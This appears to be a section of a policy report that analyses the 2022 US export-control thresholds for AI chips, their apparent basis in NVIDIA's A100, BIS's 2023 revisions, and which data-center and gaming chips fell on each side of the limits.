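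### Whether link speed identifies training

BIS needed a way to restrict chips for AI data centers without restricting every fast graphics chip. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published the same month as the rule, describes the condition as an attempt to restrict only chips "designed to be networked together" in the facilities that train and run large models. China could still buy highly parallel chips for individual computers, such as those in game consoles.

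The condition has a sound technical basis on this point. Games run on one GPU, and so does much medical imaging, video editing and small-scale AI work. A chip for these purposes needs fast arithmetic and memory but sends little data to other GPUs. A limit on arithmetic speed alone would treat it like a data-center chip of the same speed. Bill Drexel of the think tank CNAS, quoted in *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse*, thought the United States might adopt such a limit because it would be simpler than looking for a "sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth". The article warned that this would restrict less powerful chips, possibly including the GPUs used for video games.

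The condition is less effective at distinguishing training from inference. A model too large for one chip also needs several chips when it answers questions, and they often share its layers by tensor parallelism. When such a model reads a prompt of 2,048 tokens, it performs the same forward pass as in the example, so the slower link causes the same 5 percent loss. When it writes the answer, it handles only one new token per user at a time. With 64 users at once, each of the eight chips would take about 0.23 milliseconds to read its share of the layer's weights from memory. The two all-reduces would take 0.018 milliseconds over the faster link and 0.028 over the slower one, leaving aside the fixed delays. The slower link would therefore cause a loss of under 4 percent, close to the figure for training.

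A limit on link speed can separate training from serving users far better if it applies to a whole group of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a very slow connection to the outside. An answer of 1,000 tokens is a few thousand bytes and would pass easily, but a gradient would not, since even the 128-million-weight model produces 256 million bytes for every update. The group could therefore serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising, though they list advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over separate sites, among the main obstacles to checking what data centers do. BIS could not have achieved this in an export rule, because a chip's data sheet does not show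 how the buyer will connect it.

The most damaging objection is that a manufacturer can reduce link speed without changing the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. According to CSIS's 2025 paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, US officials expected that a chip designed to meet one condition but not the other would take several years to develop, as usual. They did not know that NVIDIA could lower the link speed of finished A100s by blowing small electrical fuses on the chip, as it did to make the A800. Chip designers include these fuses so they can switch off defective parts and still sell the chip.

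Buyers can also work around slow links. They can transfer data while the chips compute, divide the work so that chips exchange less data, or redesign the model. CSIS reports that many of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's methods suit chips with limited link speed. These workarounds take skilled engineers, so the condition did burden buyers somewhat. But buyers do much of the work once, in software, and can then use the result on every chip they own.

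### What the wording left open

BIS did not define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate". It told exporters to assume the highest value in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, but a brochure usually lists each type of link separately and gives no total. For a chip with 560 gigabytes per second of GPU links and 64 of PCIe, the highest printed value is 560, while the sum is 624. The words "over all inputs and outputs" suggest using the sum. They are less clear about connections that can serve as either of two types of link, which an exporter should presumably count once, at the faster setting. Programmable chips raised the same difficulty here as with the processing score. A commenter told BIS that these chips have no inherent communications capability until someone configures them.

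Packages that contain several dies, or separate pieces of silicon, were harder to classify. Dies in one package often exchange data with each other much faster than the package exchanges data with anything outside it. The control list counts both single-die and multichip circuits as integrated circuits, and BIS did not specify whether to measure each die or the whole package.

Suppose a package contains two dies, each with a processing score of 3,000. The dies exchange 1,000 gigabytes per second with each other, and each exchanges 200 gigabytes per second with chips outside the package. The package as a whole scores 6,000 but transfers only 400 gigabytes per second, because traffic between the dies stays inside it. Each die on its own transfers 1,200 gigabytes per second but scores only 3,000. Either way, the product falls outside 3A090. It would meet both conditions only if an official took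 the score from the package and the transfer rate from the die.

Network switches can far exceed the data-transfer limit because moving data is all they do. A switch chip advertised at 12.8 terabits per second moves 1,600 gigabytes per second in each direction. The rule adds both directions, giving 3,200, more than five times the limit. Only the processing score could keep such a chip out of 3A090, and the loose definition of "operations" made that score uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 reply relied partly on the fact that 4A090 is in the control list's category for computers, where the bureau would not classify a router or switch. That reasoning suits ordinary telecommunications equipment, but it less clearly covers a switch chip that only connects the GPUs inside an AI server.

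### BIS's contradictory answer in 2023

One commenter asked BIS to add a technical note or formal definition explaining how to calculate the transfer rate. In the revised rule of October 2023 (Topic 21), BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" (an ECCN is a control-list number) and that new technical notes would make the criterion clearer.

The text of the revised entry contradicts the reply. Its tests use only total processing performance and performance density, which is that performance divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon. None of the four new technical notes mentions a transfer rate. BIS's press release of 17 October 2023, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), announced that the rule "removes 'interconnect bandwidth' as a parameter for identifying restricted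 chips". BIS said it based the changes on public comments, recent technology and its analysis of how the first rule affected national security. In the rule, it wrote that it had learned of other chips that could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted.

The reply to Topic 21 is therefore wrong about 3A090. It may be left over from an earlier draft, though BIS did not explain it. Exporters have to follow the entry, and since 17 November 2023 a chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 has met it however slow its links are. To spare gaming cards without using link speed, BIS excluded chips below 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", which made the exclusion depend partly on how a company markets its chip.

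3A991.p still has a transfer-rate test, set at 150 gigabytes per second. BIS also rewrote the notes to that entry and deleted the instruction to use the manufacturer's highest claimed transfer rate, which left the commenter who had asked for a definition with less guidance than before.

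## Why the lines were drawn at 4800 and 600

Both thresholds closely match the specifications of one product, NVIDIA's A100. The chip scores 4,992, which is 4 percent above the processing threshold, and its NVLink connections to other GPUs carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers, 312 trillion operations per second, multiplied by 16. The 4,800 threshold looks like the same calculation with the speed rounded down to 300 trillion.

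The rounding left a small margin. If BIS had set the threshold at 4,992, NVIDIA could have stayed below it by running the same chip slightly slower. At 4,800, the company would have had to lower the clock speed from 1.41 to about 1.35 billion ticks per second, or switch off five of the chip's 108 processing blocks. Either change reduces the chip's speed by less than 5 percent, so the threshold covered the A100 but not a slightly slower version of it. The PCIe connection provided the margin on transfer speed, so NVIDIA would have had to remove two of the twelve NVLink connections to get below 600.

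### The August 2022 filing

NVIDIA described a similar threshold about five weeks before BIS released the rule. On 26 August 2022, the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The requirement also covered any future NVIDIA chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip transfer rate both reached "thresholds that are roughly equivalent to the A100". WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022) quotes this wording from NVIDIA's report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

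NVIDIA's description is the best evidence that officials worked from the A100. It uses the same two quantities as 3A090 and likewise requires a chip to reach both. The word "roughly" also fits a threshold 4 percent below the A100's score. But NVIDIA was paraphrasing a government letter and gave no figures. Kendler would not confirm that BIS had sent such letters, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) notes that the rule followed the notices to NVIDIA and AMD.

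The government seems to have sent the letter before settling the practical consequences. NVIDIA warned that the requirement might delay the H100, because some of the chip's development took place in China. SiliconANGLE's *US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and Russia* (2022) reports that by 1 September the government had authorized the exports needed to continue that work and had allowed NVIDIA to fill A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility for another year. The company estimated that about $400 million of potential sales to China were at risk, out of forecast quarterly revenue of $5.9 billion.

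The A100 had been on the market for about two years, and its successor, the H100, scores more than three times the threshold, although Kendler told exporters that the measures covered only the most advanced chips of the day. The A100 was therefore the least powerful NVIDIA chip that BIS wanted to restrict, and BIS set the threshold just below it.

BIS could have set a lower threshold. The V100, the A100's predecessor, scores 125 × 16, or 2,000, so any threshold between about 2,000 and 4,992 would have separated the two generations. BIS chose 4800, near the top of that range, which restricted fewer products, in keeping with Kendler's promise that the measures were narrow. This also let manufacturers sell China chips more than twice as fast as the V100, even with the fastest links.

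### What BIS has not explained

BIS did not explain either number in the rule, in Kendler's briefing, or in the answers to exporters' questions that it published in October 2022 and January 2023. Those documents do not record who proposed the figures, what alternatives officials considered, or whether anyone tested how well chips on either side of the threshold could train a model. The link to the A100 is therefore an inference. It would be quite a coincidence for both numbers to fit the same chip so closely, even though round numbers such as 300 and 600 might appeal to a regulator anyway. NVIDIA's filing makes coincidence very unlikely.

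An unpublished explanation for the thresholds may exist. One commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish the policy reasons for its controls on electronics and computers, or at least to show them to its technical advisory committees (TACs). BIS replied in 2023 that it tries to give the committees this background, "particularly during closed TAC sessions".

A threshold based on a product reflects what a company was selling, which may have little to do with what a weapons designer needs. Another commenter cited research that China's military systems rely mainly on older, less sophisticated chips made in China. BIS conceded that some weapons might not need the most advanced chips, but said that such chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons. That is a reason to restrict advanced chips in general, but it doesn't explain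 why a chip with a score of 4,800 should be a concern and one with 4,700 should not.

### Why the threshold did not rise with the market

National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan called the earlier American approach a "sliding scale". The United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, so it could release older technology as newer products appeared. Sullivan rejected this in favor of the largest possible lead.

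If the policy had been to keep China one generation behind, BIS would have allowed free sale of the A100 to China when the H100 arrived. The best American chip would then have remained about three times as fast as the best one China could buy freely. With a fixed threshold, the gap grows. The A100 scores 1.04 times the threshold and the H100 3.3 times. If each later generation tripled the speed again, the next two would score about 10 and 30 times the threshold. Sullivan's aim explains why BIS planned no increases to the threshold, but not why it chose the original level.

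Industry wanted regular review of the controls. One commenter pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law under which BIS made the rule, requires the government to evaluate controls continually so that they do not harm American technological leadership. Another cited Sullivan's goal of keeping a large lead and argued that the United States would struggle to achieve it if it acted alone, alienated its allies and stopped its companies from selling consumer technology abroad.

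BIS agreed to review the controls regularly, including numerical limits that "over time may need to be reevaluated". But it said the purpose was to make the controls more effective, which could mean tightening them. Its first full review, in 2023, kept the 4,800 figure and extended the controls to more chips. The first big relaxation for chips far above the threshold did not change the figure either. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including NVIDIA's H200.

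The control list already contained an outdated limit. Entry 3A991 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 text still covers processors with a clock speed above 25 megahertz. The A100's clock runs 56 times as fast, and almost any modern computer's processor exceeds the limit. This does little harm because the entry mainly affects trade with a few heavily sanctioned countries. A similarly outdated limit in 3A090 would eventually put ordinary products under a licence requirement for a major market. BIS recognized the risk in 2023, when it excluded some chips that are not for data centers so that its new, lower limits would not "increasingly control" them. However, the exclusion stops at 4,800, so it does not cover graphics cards whose performance rises past that figure.

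### Earlier limits on computer speed

The United States had restricted computer exports by speed for decades before 2022, and it had changed how it measured speed. The earlier measures help explain why BIS needed a new one for AI chips.

In the 1990s and early 2000s, officials used composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like the 2022 score, CTP gave longer numbers more weight. It multiplied a processor's speed by 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96), or 1 for 64-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The full method had further steps, but applying these weights to the A100's advertised speeds shows how CTP differs from the 2022 score.

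| Number format on the A100 | TOPS | CTP weight | Weighted speed | 2022 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 19.5 | 1 | 19.5 | 1,248 |
| 32-bit (TF32) | 156 | 2/3 | 104 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 1/2 | 156 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 5/12 | 260 | 4,992 |

With the CTP weights, the A100's score rises each time the bit length is halved, because its speed doubles while the weight falls by much less than half. A chip designed for 8-bit arithmetic would score far higher than one of similar size designed for 16-bit arithmetic. In the 2022 measure, the weight is proportional to the bit length, which cancels the doubling in speed.

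Regulators had to raise the CTP limits repeatedly as commercial computers got faster. For civilian buyers in China and similar countries, the limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. Bureau of Industry and Security guidance for such exports mentions a system of 209,000 MTOPS. A single A100 comes to 156 million MTOPS on the 16-bit row of the table, almost 750 times as much. The old rules were also more permissive. About 90 percent of licences for "Tier 3" countries, the group that included China, came with a standard plan for safeguarding the computer after delivery, whereas reviewers in 2022 started from a presumption of denial.

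A more basic difficulty was that buyers could link many computers below the limit to get the performance of one above it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that MTOPS was an outdated measure and that controls on individual machines had become ineffective. A limit on single chips has the same weakness. The 600-gigabyte condition only partly addressed it, because a buyer could still build a cluster from chips with slower links.

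In 2006, BIS replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only floating-point arithmetic at 64 bits or more. APP is measured in weighted teraFLOPS (WT), with a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The metric suited the simulation of weapons and weather.

The general limit for computers rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.75 WT in 2006 to 29 WT by 2022, and one commenter on the new rule expected it to reach 70 WT soon. The limit was lower, at 15 WT, for some technology used to develop or produce computers, and was only 0.0128 WT in the entry for ordinary computers, which mainly concerns sanctioned countries.

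APP largely fails to measure what makes a chip useful for AI. A chip that handled only 16-bit numbers would contribute nothing to a computer's APP, however fast it was. The A100 performs 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so it contributes 5.9 or 17.6 WT, depending on the weight. A computer with one A100 would be below the 29 WT limit. At the lower weight, a server with eight comes to 47 WT, above 29 but below 70.

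The old and new limits are in different units. The commenter who mentioned the increase to 70 WT thought they were inconsistent, and that the new one was higher "by an order of magnitude". However, a chip that reached 4,800 through 64-bit arithmetic alone would perform 75 trillion operations per second, equal to 22.5 or 67.5 WT, which is not far from the old limit. The difference is large only for chips like the A100 that get most of their speed from arithmetic on short numbers. BIS replied that APP measures performance across several chips, while 3A090 covers the performance of a single chip. It acknowledged that one computer could exceed both limits, in which case the stricter China control still applied.

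### The lower tier at 8 TOPS or 150 gigabytes per second

The limits in 3A991.p, the entry for less powerful chips, are far lower than those in 3A090. Its transfer rate limit of 150 gigabytes per second is a quarter of the 600 in 3A090. How its 8 TOPS limit compares with 4,800 depends on the chip's bit length, because BIS left that out of the limit. For a chip that works at 16 bits, 8 TOPS corresponds to a score of 128, less than 3 percent of 4,800. BIS did not explain these numbers either.

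A companion paragraph, 4A994.l, covers computers that contain a chip above the 3A991.p limit. Together, the two paragraphs cover many consumer electronics. In 2023, BIS made items under both eligible for License Exception Consumer Communications Devices, an existing exemption for products such as personal computers and phones. BIS would have had little reason to do this if only data-center equipment exceeded the limits.

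Chips in this tier were on the control list, but that alone did not mean they needed a licence for China. The listing mattered because the rule's supercomputer control applied to certain listed items. An exporter could sell a 10-TOPS processor to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence, but needed one if it knew the processor would go into a Chinese supercomputer. One commenter complained that even a standard laptop might need a licence if someone "used" it in a supercomputer. BIS answered that its definition of a supercomputer was clear enough.

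### How many A100s make a supercomputer

The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (100,000 teraFLOPS) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The two speeds are equivalent under the chip threshold, which multiplies speed by bit length, since 100 × 64 and 200 × 32 are both 6,400. The volume equals that of 400 racks, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high, which would cover 6,400 square feet of floor. It can include the gaps between racks and extend over adjacent floors.

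Kendler called these machines "exascale", which normally means 1,000 petaflops, ten times the 64-bit limit. The word is ambiguous because supercomputer specialists traditionally count 64-bit operations, while figures for AI systems may count shorter ones, as HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* explains. A group of A100s that just reaches 100 petaflops at 64 bits would reach 1,600 at 16 bits, so it would be exascale only if 16-bit operations were counted.

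The number of A100s it takes to make a supercomputer also depends on which arithmetic is counted, because the chip's matrix blocks and general-purpose units run at different speeds.

| Arithmetic counted | Speed of one A100 (teraFLOPS) | Limit (petaflops) | A100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, matrix blocks | 19.5 | 100 | 5,129 |
| 64-bit, general-purpose units | 9.7 | 100 | 10,310 |
| 32-bit, general-purpose units | 19.5 | 200 | 10,257 |
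| TF32, matrix blocks | 156 | 200 | 1,283 |

A system needs to meet only one of the limits. The phrase "maximum theoretical compute capacity" suggests that the 64-bit speed of the matrix blocks counts. If it does, 5,129 chips are enough, and the 32-bit figure of 10,257 is irrelevant. If TF32 counts as 32-bit arithmetic, the number of chips falls to 1,283, or about 160 servers with eight GPUs each, and the definition would cover many more AI data centers.

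BIS left the status of TF32 open. Its October 2022 and January 2023 answers to exporters do not address it, and Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a law firm's summary of later answers, reports no guidance on it. The trade press seems to have assumed ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* gives the supercomputer limit as 200 petaflops of "FP32", the usual abbreviation for such arithmetic. The article also attributes NVIDIA's loss of A100 sales to that limit, although 3A090 restricted the A100 whether or not the buyer was building a supercomputer.

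The narrower reading is probably right, because BIS wrote "single-precision (32-bit)". Single precision is the established name for a format with 24 significant bits, and TF32 has only 11. A cautious exporter supplying a Chinese site with 2,000 A100-class chips would still have had good reason to ask BIS first.

The space limit would rarely have kept a system from counting as a supercomputer. With four eight-GPU servers to a rack, 5,129 A100s need 161 racks, well under half of the 400 that the definition allows. An operator might instead have avoided the definition by putting 2,600 chips in each of two distant halls. Each hall would have about 51 petaflops, and on a literal reading neither would be a supercomputer. BIS told one commenter that it did not have in mind computers connected over long distances through the internet. It did not discuss two halls on the same site with a fast private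 link.

Exporters also had to judge facilities they could not inspect. Kendler advised them to consult BIS if they had public information about a buyer's petaflops but none about its floor space. A commenter noted that a Chinese operator could start below the limit and quietly add equipment from other suppliers, which would make an earlier statement about the computer's use worthless. BIS replied that it did not expect exporters to collect statements from every computer user in China, only to consider the information they had. It also said it would keep adding supercomputer operators to its list of restricted organisations.

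The supercomputer definition has another gap for AI, because it excludes arithmetic shorter than 32 bits. Ten thousand chips that each performed 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second would have a combined speed of 2,500 petaflops. Each chip would score 4,000, below the 4,800 threshold, and need no licence under 3A090. If the chips had no 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, the installation would have a capacity of zero under the supercomputer definition. Real AI chips usually have some 32-bit circuits, but these may provide only a small part of the chips' speed.

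## Which data-center chips and consumer cards fell on each side

The table compares the main AI chips of the period, including a few from 2023, with the two thresholds in 3A090, a processing score of 4,800 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Scores use the best dense rate, and transfer rates include PCIe and count both directions. A dagger (†) marks an approximate figure from a secondary list or commonly quoted specifications.

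| Chip | TOPS | Bits | Score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Limits reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | about 664 | Both |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | about 1,028† | Both |
| AMD MI250 | 362.1† | 16 | 5,794† | above 600† | Both |
| AMD MI250X | 383† | 16 | 6,128† | about 864† | Both |
| Intel Max 1550 | 1,678† | 8 | 13,424† | about 976† | Both |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 865† | 8 | 6,920† | about 664† | Both |
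| NVIDIA V100 | 125 | 16 | 2,000 | about 332† | Neither |
| NVIDIA A30 | 165† | 16 | 2,640† | about 264† | Neither |
| NVIDIA A40 | 149.7 | 16 | 2,395 | about 177† | Neither |
| NVIDIA L40 | 362 | 8 | 2,896 | about 64 | Neither |
| AMD MI100 | 184.6† | 16 | 2,954† | about 340† | Neither |
| AMD MI210 | 181† | 16 | 2,896† | about 364† | Neither |
| GeForce RTX 3090 | 284 | 8 | 2,272 | about 177† | Neither |
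| GeForce RTX 4080 | 389.9 | 8 | 3,119 | about 64 | Neither |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 256† | 16 | 4,096† | well below 600† | Neither |
| Google TPU v4 | 275† | 16 | 4,400† | 540 to just over 600† | Neither, or transfer only |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 8 | 5,285 | about 64 | Processing only |
| NVIDIA L40S | 733† | 8 | 5,864† | about 64† | Processing only |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320† | 16 | 5,120† | 392† plus PCIe | Processing only |
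| Graphcore Bow | 350† | 16 | 5,600† | about 384† | Processing only |
| Xilinx Versal Premium (largest) | 206 | 8 | 1,648 | 1,125 or more | Transfer only |
| Switch chip, 25.6 terabits per second | none advertised | – | – | 6,400 | Transfer only |

Every GPU in the table that reaches 600 gigabytes per second also scores more than 4,800, so the transfer rate alone determined which of these GPUs met the threshold. The processing test mattered for programmable chips and network switches, and possibly for Google's TPU v4. Without the transfer condition, four more chips in the table would have met the threshold, including a gaming card.

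A chip only had to be below one of the two limits for a company to ship it to China. arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, a list of chip specifications, incorrectly says that it had to be below both.

### Chips that reached both limits

The H100, then NVIDIA's fastest chip, is far above both limits. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives its NVLink speed as 450 gigabytes per second, but that figure counts only one direction. The rule counts both, so NVLink contributes 900 gigabytes per second and PCIe adds about 128. An exporter who compared the 450 with the limit of 600 would have wrongly concluded that the chip needed no licence.

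AMD's MI250 contains two dies, and the one-die MI210 is essentially half of it. The MI210 scores about 2,896 and the MI250 about 5,794. BIS left open whether to measure each die or the whole package, and the MI250's status depends on that choice because each of its dies is well below 4,800. AMD said in August 2022 that the government's letter to the company stopped exports of the MI250 to China, and that it did not expect the older MI100 to be affected, so officials were apparently measuring the whole package.

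The MI250 would have met the processing condition even without fast modes for AI. AMD designed it for scientific supercomputers as well as AI, and its matrix blocks perform about 90.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second. That gives a score of 5,792, almost the same as its 16-bit score, whereas the A100 scores only 1,248 at 64 bits.

Intel had two chips over both limits. The Max 1550, a GPU launched a month after the rule, scores nearly three times the performance threshold and has 16 links to other GPUs. Gaudi 2, a neural-network accelerator, uses standard Ethernet instead of a proprietary link. Its original design had 24 ports of 100 gigabits per second, which gives 300 gigabytes per second each way, or 600 in total. That matches the A100's NVLink, and PCIe adds more bandwidth. Intel later made versions of both chips with slower links for China.

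### Data-center chips below both limits

OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 on V100s, which score 2,000 and fall below both limits. Two A30s, also below both limits, have a combined score of 5,280, compared with 4,992 for one A100. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was adding a limit on performance density because people could get around the existing limits by buying more of a smaller data-center chip.

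Two smaller chips are a poorer substitute for one larger chip when the work requires constant communication between them. The A30's NVLink connection carries 200 gigabytes per second, a third of the A100's. The A40's NVLink only joins cards in pairs, so a larger group has to communicate over PCIe. NVIDIA's white paper on the GA102 chip, which the A40 uses, says a pair has 96 gigabytes of memory for "massive AI models and datasets".

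The L40, which NVIDIA announced shortly before the rule, has no NVLink and was below both limits. NVIDIA was nevertheless selling it for data centers and for training, two of the uses that most concerned BIS. The company's white paper on its Ada generation of GPUs calls the L40 "the ideal platform for single-GPU AI training and development".

The L40's score would double to 5,792 if an exporter counted its general-purpose units as well as its matrix blocks, as BIS's definition of peak speed seems to require. The general-purpose units perform 90.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which adds 2,896 points. The chip also has a circuit that tracks how pixels move between video frames, which NVIDIA rates at 307 TOPS without giving a bit length. At 8 bits, this circuit would add another 2,456 points, although it is of no use for training a language model.

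The same question applies to the RTX 4080, whose pixel-tracking circuit alone could raise its score from 3,119 to 5,559. The answer did not affect whether either product needed a licence, because both have only a PCIe connection and so do not meet the transfer condition. Many of the doubts about the processing score made no difference to licensing for the same reason.

### Programmable chips and network switches

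Versal Premium is a family of programmable chips from Xilinx, which AMD bought in 2022. Xilinx's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2022) gives a range of 36 to 206 TOPS at 8 bits, so the scores run from 288 to 1,648. A company announcement on the trade site Design & Reuse puts the family's serial bandwidth at up to 9 terabits per second, or 1,125 gigabytes per second. The rule counts both directions, so if that figure covers only one, the total is 2,250. Either way, the largest chips are far above 600 gigabytes per second, though smaller ones with fewer connections may be below it.

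The scores of these chips would be much less certain if BIS had meant to count every operation on a single bit. The largest Versal Premium has about 7.35 million logic cells. If each cell performed one single-bit operation per clock tick, the chip would reach 4,800 at 653 million ticks per second, a plausible speed for such hardware. It would then meet both conditions. But Xilinx advertises a TOPS figure, and the instruction to use the manufacturer's highest claim suggests that the much lower score applies.

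Network switches exceed the transfer limit by even more. SemiAnalysis lists switches rated at 25.6 terabits per second among the equipment that connects H100 servers. That rating equals 6,400 gigabytes per second under the rule.

### Foreign and in-house designs near the limits

Huawei's Ascend 910 is hard to place because quoted speeds for the family range from 256 to 320 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which give scores of 4,096 to 5,120. Arthurchiao.art lists the 910B, a 2023 version, at 320 trillion, with links that carry 392 gigabytes per second in total. Even with a fast PCIe connection, the total stays below 600. Each pair of chips is linked at 56 gigabytes per second, while an A100 can direct all 600 to one neighbor, but this difference doesn't matter under the rule because the limit applies to the total over all connections.

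The classification had little practical effect on Huawei. The United States had already cut the company off from foreign chip factories in 2020 under a separate rule, and chips made and sold inside China are not exports.

Of the chips in the table that did not meet the threshold, Google's TPU v4 is the closest to both limits. Its processing score of 4,400 is 8 percent below the limit. It has six links to neighboring chips, and published figures put each link at 45 or 50 gigabytes per second each way, for a total of 540 or 600, not counting the connection to the host computer. The processing score alone keeps the chip out of 3A090, whichever bandwidth figure is correct.

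Google did not generally sell TPUs, but customers could rent them through its cloud service. The 2022 rule restricted shipments of chips and barely covered rented computing power. A commenter warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese users could run their work on computers outside China. BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond.

Graphcore, a British company, launched the Bow processor in 2022. It was a faster version of an earlier chip, with a score of about 5,600, up from about 4,000. Its links carry only around 320 gigabytes per second, plus PCIe, so Bow could go to China without a licence under 3A090, even if American technology used in its manufacture brought it under US law.

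### A gaming card that outscored the A100

NVIDIA began selling the GeForce RTX 4090 on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS released the rule and nine days before the chip controls took effect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets* gives its launch price as $1,599. The card performs 660.6 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 660.6 × 8, or 5,285, which is 10 percent above the processing threshold and 6 percent above the A100's score.

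The previous top gaming card, the RTX 3090 Ti, had gone on sale seven months earlier and scored 2,560. The best consumer card went from about half the threshold to above it in one generation. BIS presumably knew the new card's specifications, which NVIDIA had announced in September, but did not mention the card in the rule.

The RTX 4090 connects to other chips only through PCIe, so its transfer rate is about 64 gigabytes per second, roughly a tenth of the limit. Even if its arithmetic speed more than doubled, the card would still need no licence under 3A090.

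The RTX 4090's score also depends partly on how NVIDIA chose to rate its products. The RTX 4090 and the L40 use the same die design, AD102, with 512 matrix blocks switched on in the RTX 4090 and 568 in the L40. Yet NVIDIA rates the L40 at 362 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, little more than half the RTX 4090's figure. The two cards run at almost the same clock speed, so each block in the L40 has about half the rated speed. NVIDIA's white paper does not explain the difference. The L40S, a 2023 data-center card also built on AD102, has about twice the L40's rating. The table therefore lists three scores for cards with the same die design: 2,896 for the L40, 5,285 for the RTX 4090 and 5,864 for the L40S.

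### What the RTX 4090 lacks for large training runs

| | RTX 4090 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 5,285 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit speed with 32-bit running totals (teraFLOPS) | 165 | 312 |
| Memory | 24 GB | up to 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,008 | about 2,000 |
| Transfer rate (GB/s) | about 64 | about 664 |

In the usual training mode, with 16-bit numbers and 32-bit running totals, the RTX 4090 is about half as fast as the A100. Keeping the totals in 16 bits too doubles its speed to 330 teraFLOPS but is riskier in training. For 8-bit floating-point numbers, NVIDIA lists the full 660.6 teraFLOPS even with 32-bit totals. A developer who can train at 8 bits could use that speed, but 8-bit training was new in 2022.

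Memory is a more basic constraint. The A100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the RTX 4090 uses graphics memory (GDDR). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes HBM as having a very wide connection to the processor and GDDR as cheaper but slower.

A card's memory limits the size of the model it can train. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. At that rate, a 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 can hold the data for 1.5 billion weights and an 80-gigabyte A100 can hold the data for 5 billion, with no room left for the training examples. For GPT-3's 175 billion weights, a developer would need at least 117 RTX 4090s or 35 A100s to store this data.

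The larger number of cards then has to communicate over much slower links. In the earlier example, eight chips share one GPT-3-sized layer and run at half their peak speed. Eight A100s complete the forward pass in about 6.5 milliseconds. Eight RTX 4090s need 16.7 milliseconds, 11.2 for the arithmetic and 5.5 for the transfers, which is about 2.6 times as long even though each card has a higher score than an A100.

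### What the card can still do

The slow PCIe link delays training less for smaller models, because each card can hold a complete copy. Suppose eight RTX 4090s train a model with 1 billion weights, and each processes 16,384 tokens before the cards combine their gradients. The arithmetic takes about 1.2 seconds at half the peak speed. Each card then sends 3.5 gigabytes over PCIe in 0.11 seconds, which adds 9 percent to the time, or less if the card sends some gradients while it is still calculating others. At this pace, the eight cards could train the model on 20 billion tokens in under two and a half days.

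The card is also good at running trained models. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it fits on one card. The card can read those weights about 72 times a second, which limits it to about 72 tokens a second for a single user. An A100 could generate roughly twice as many. Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits makes room for larger models and speeds up generation.

A model too large for one card can be split across several, with a group of layers on each. If the model represents each token by 8,192 two-byte numbers, each card passes 16 kilobytes per token to the next. PCIe can carry that in about half a microsecond, so the lack of NVLink hardly matters.

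People also use the RTX 4090 outside gaming computers. The rental service Vast.ai lists it for between $0.06 and $2.00 an hour. NVIDIA had also marketed the earlier RTX 3090 beyond gaming, describing it in the GA102 white paper as a card for "creators, data scientists, AI developers, and extreme gamers".

### The case for sparing consumer cards

A licence system works best when there are few sales and the buyers are easy to identify. If exporters had needed licences to sell a popular gaming card, BIS would have received far more than the roughly 1,600 extra applications a year it expected. Enforcement would also have been difficult, because smugglers could have bought the cards in shops in most other countries.

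One commenter also made an economic argument, telling the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that American companies often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, which helps them stay ahead. BIS answered that it had chosen focused controls in order to restrict trade where necessary "while not impairing trade for civil applications". Most people buy gaming cards to play games, and a ban would have affected them far more than the Chinese military.

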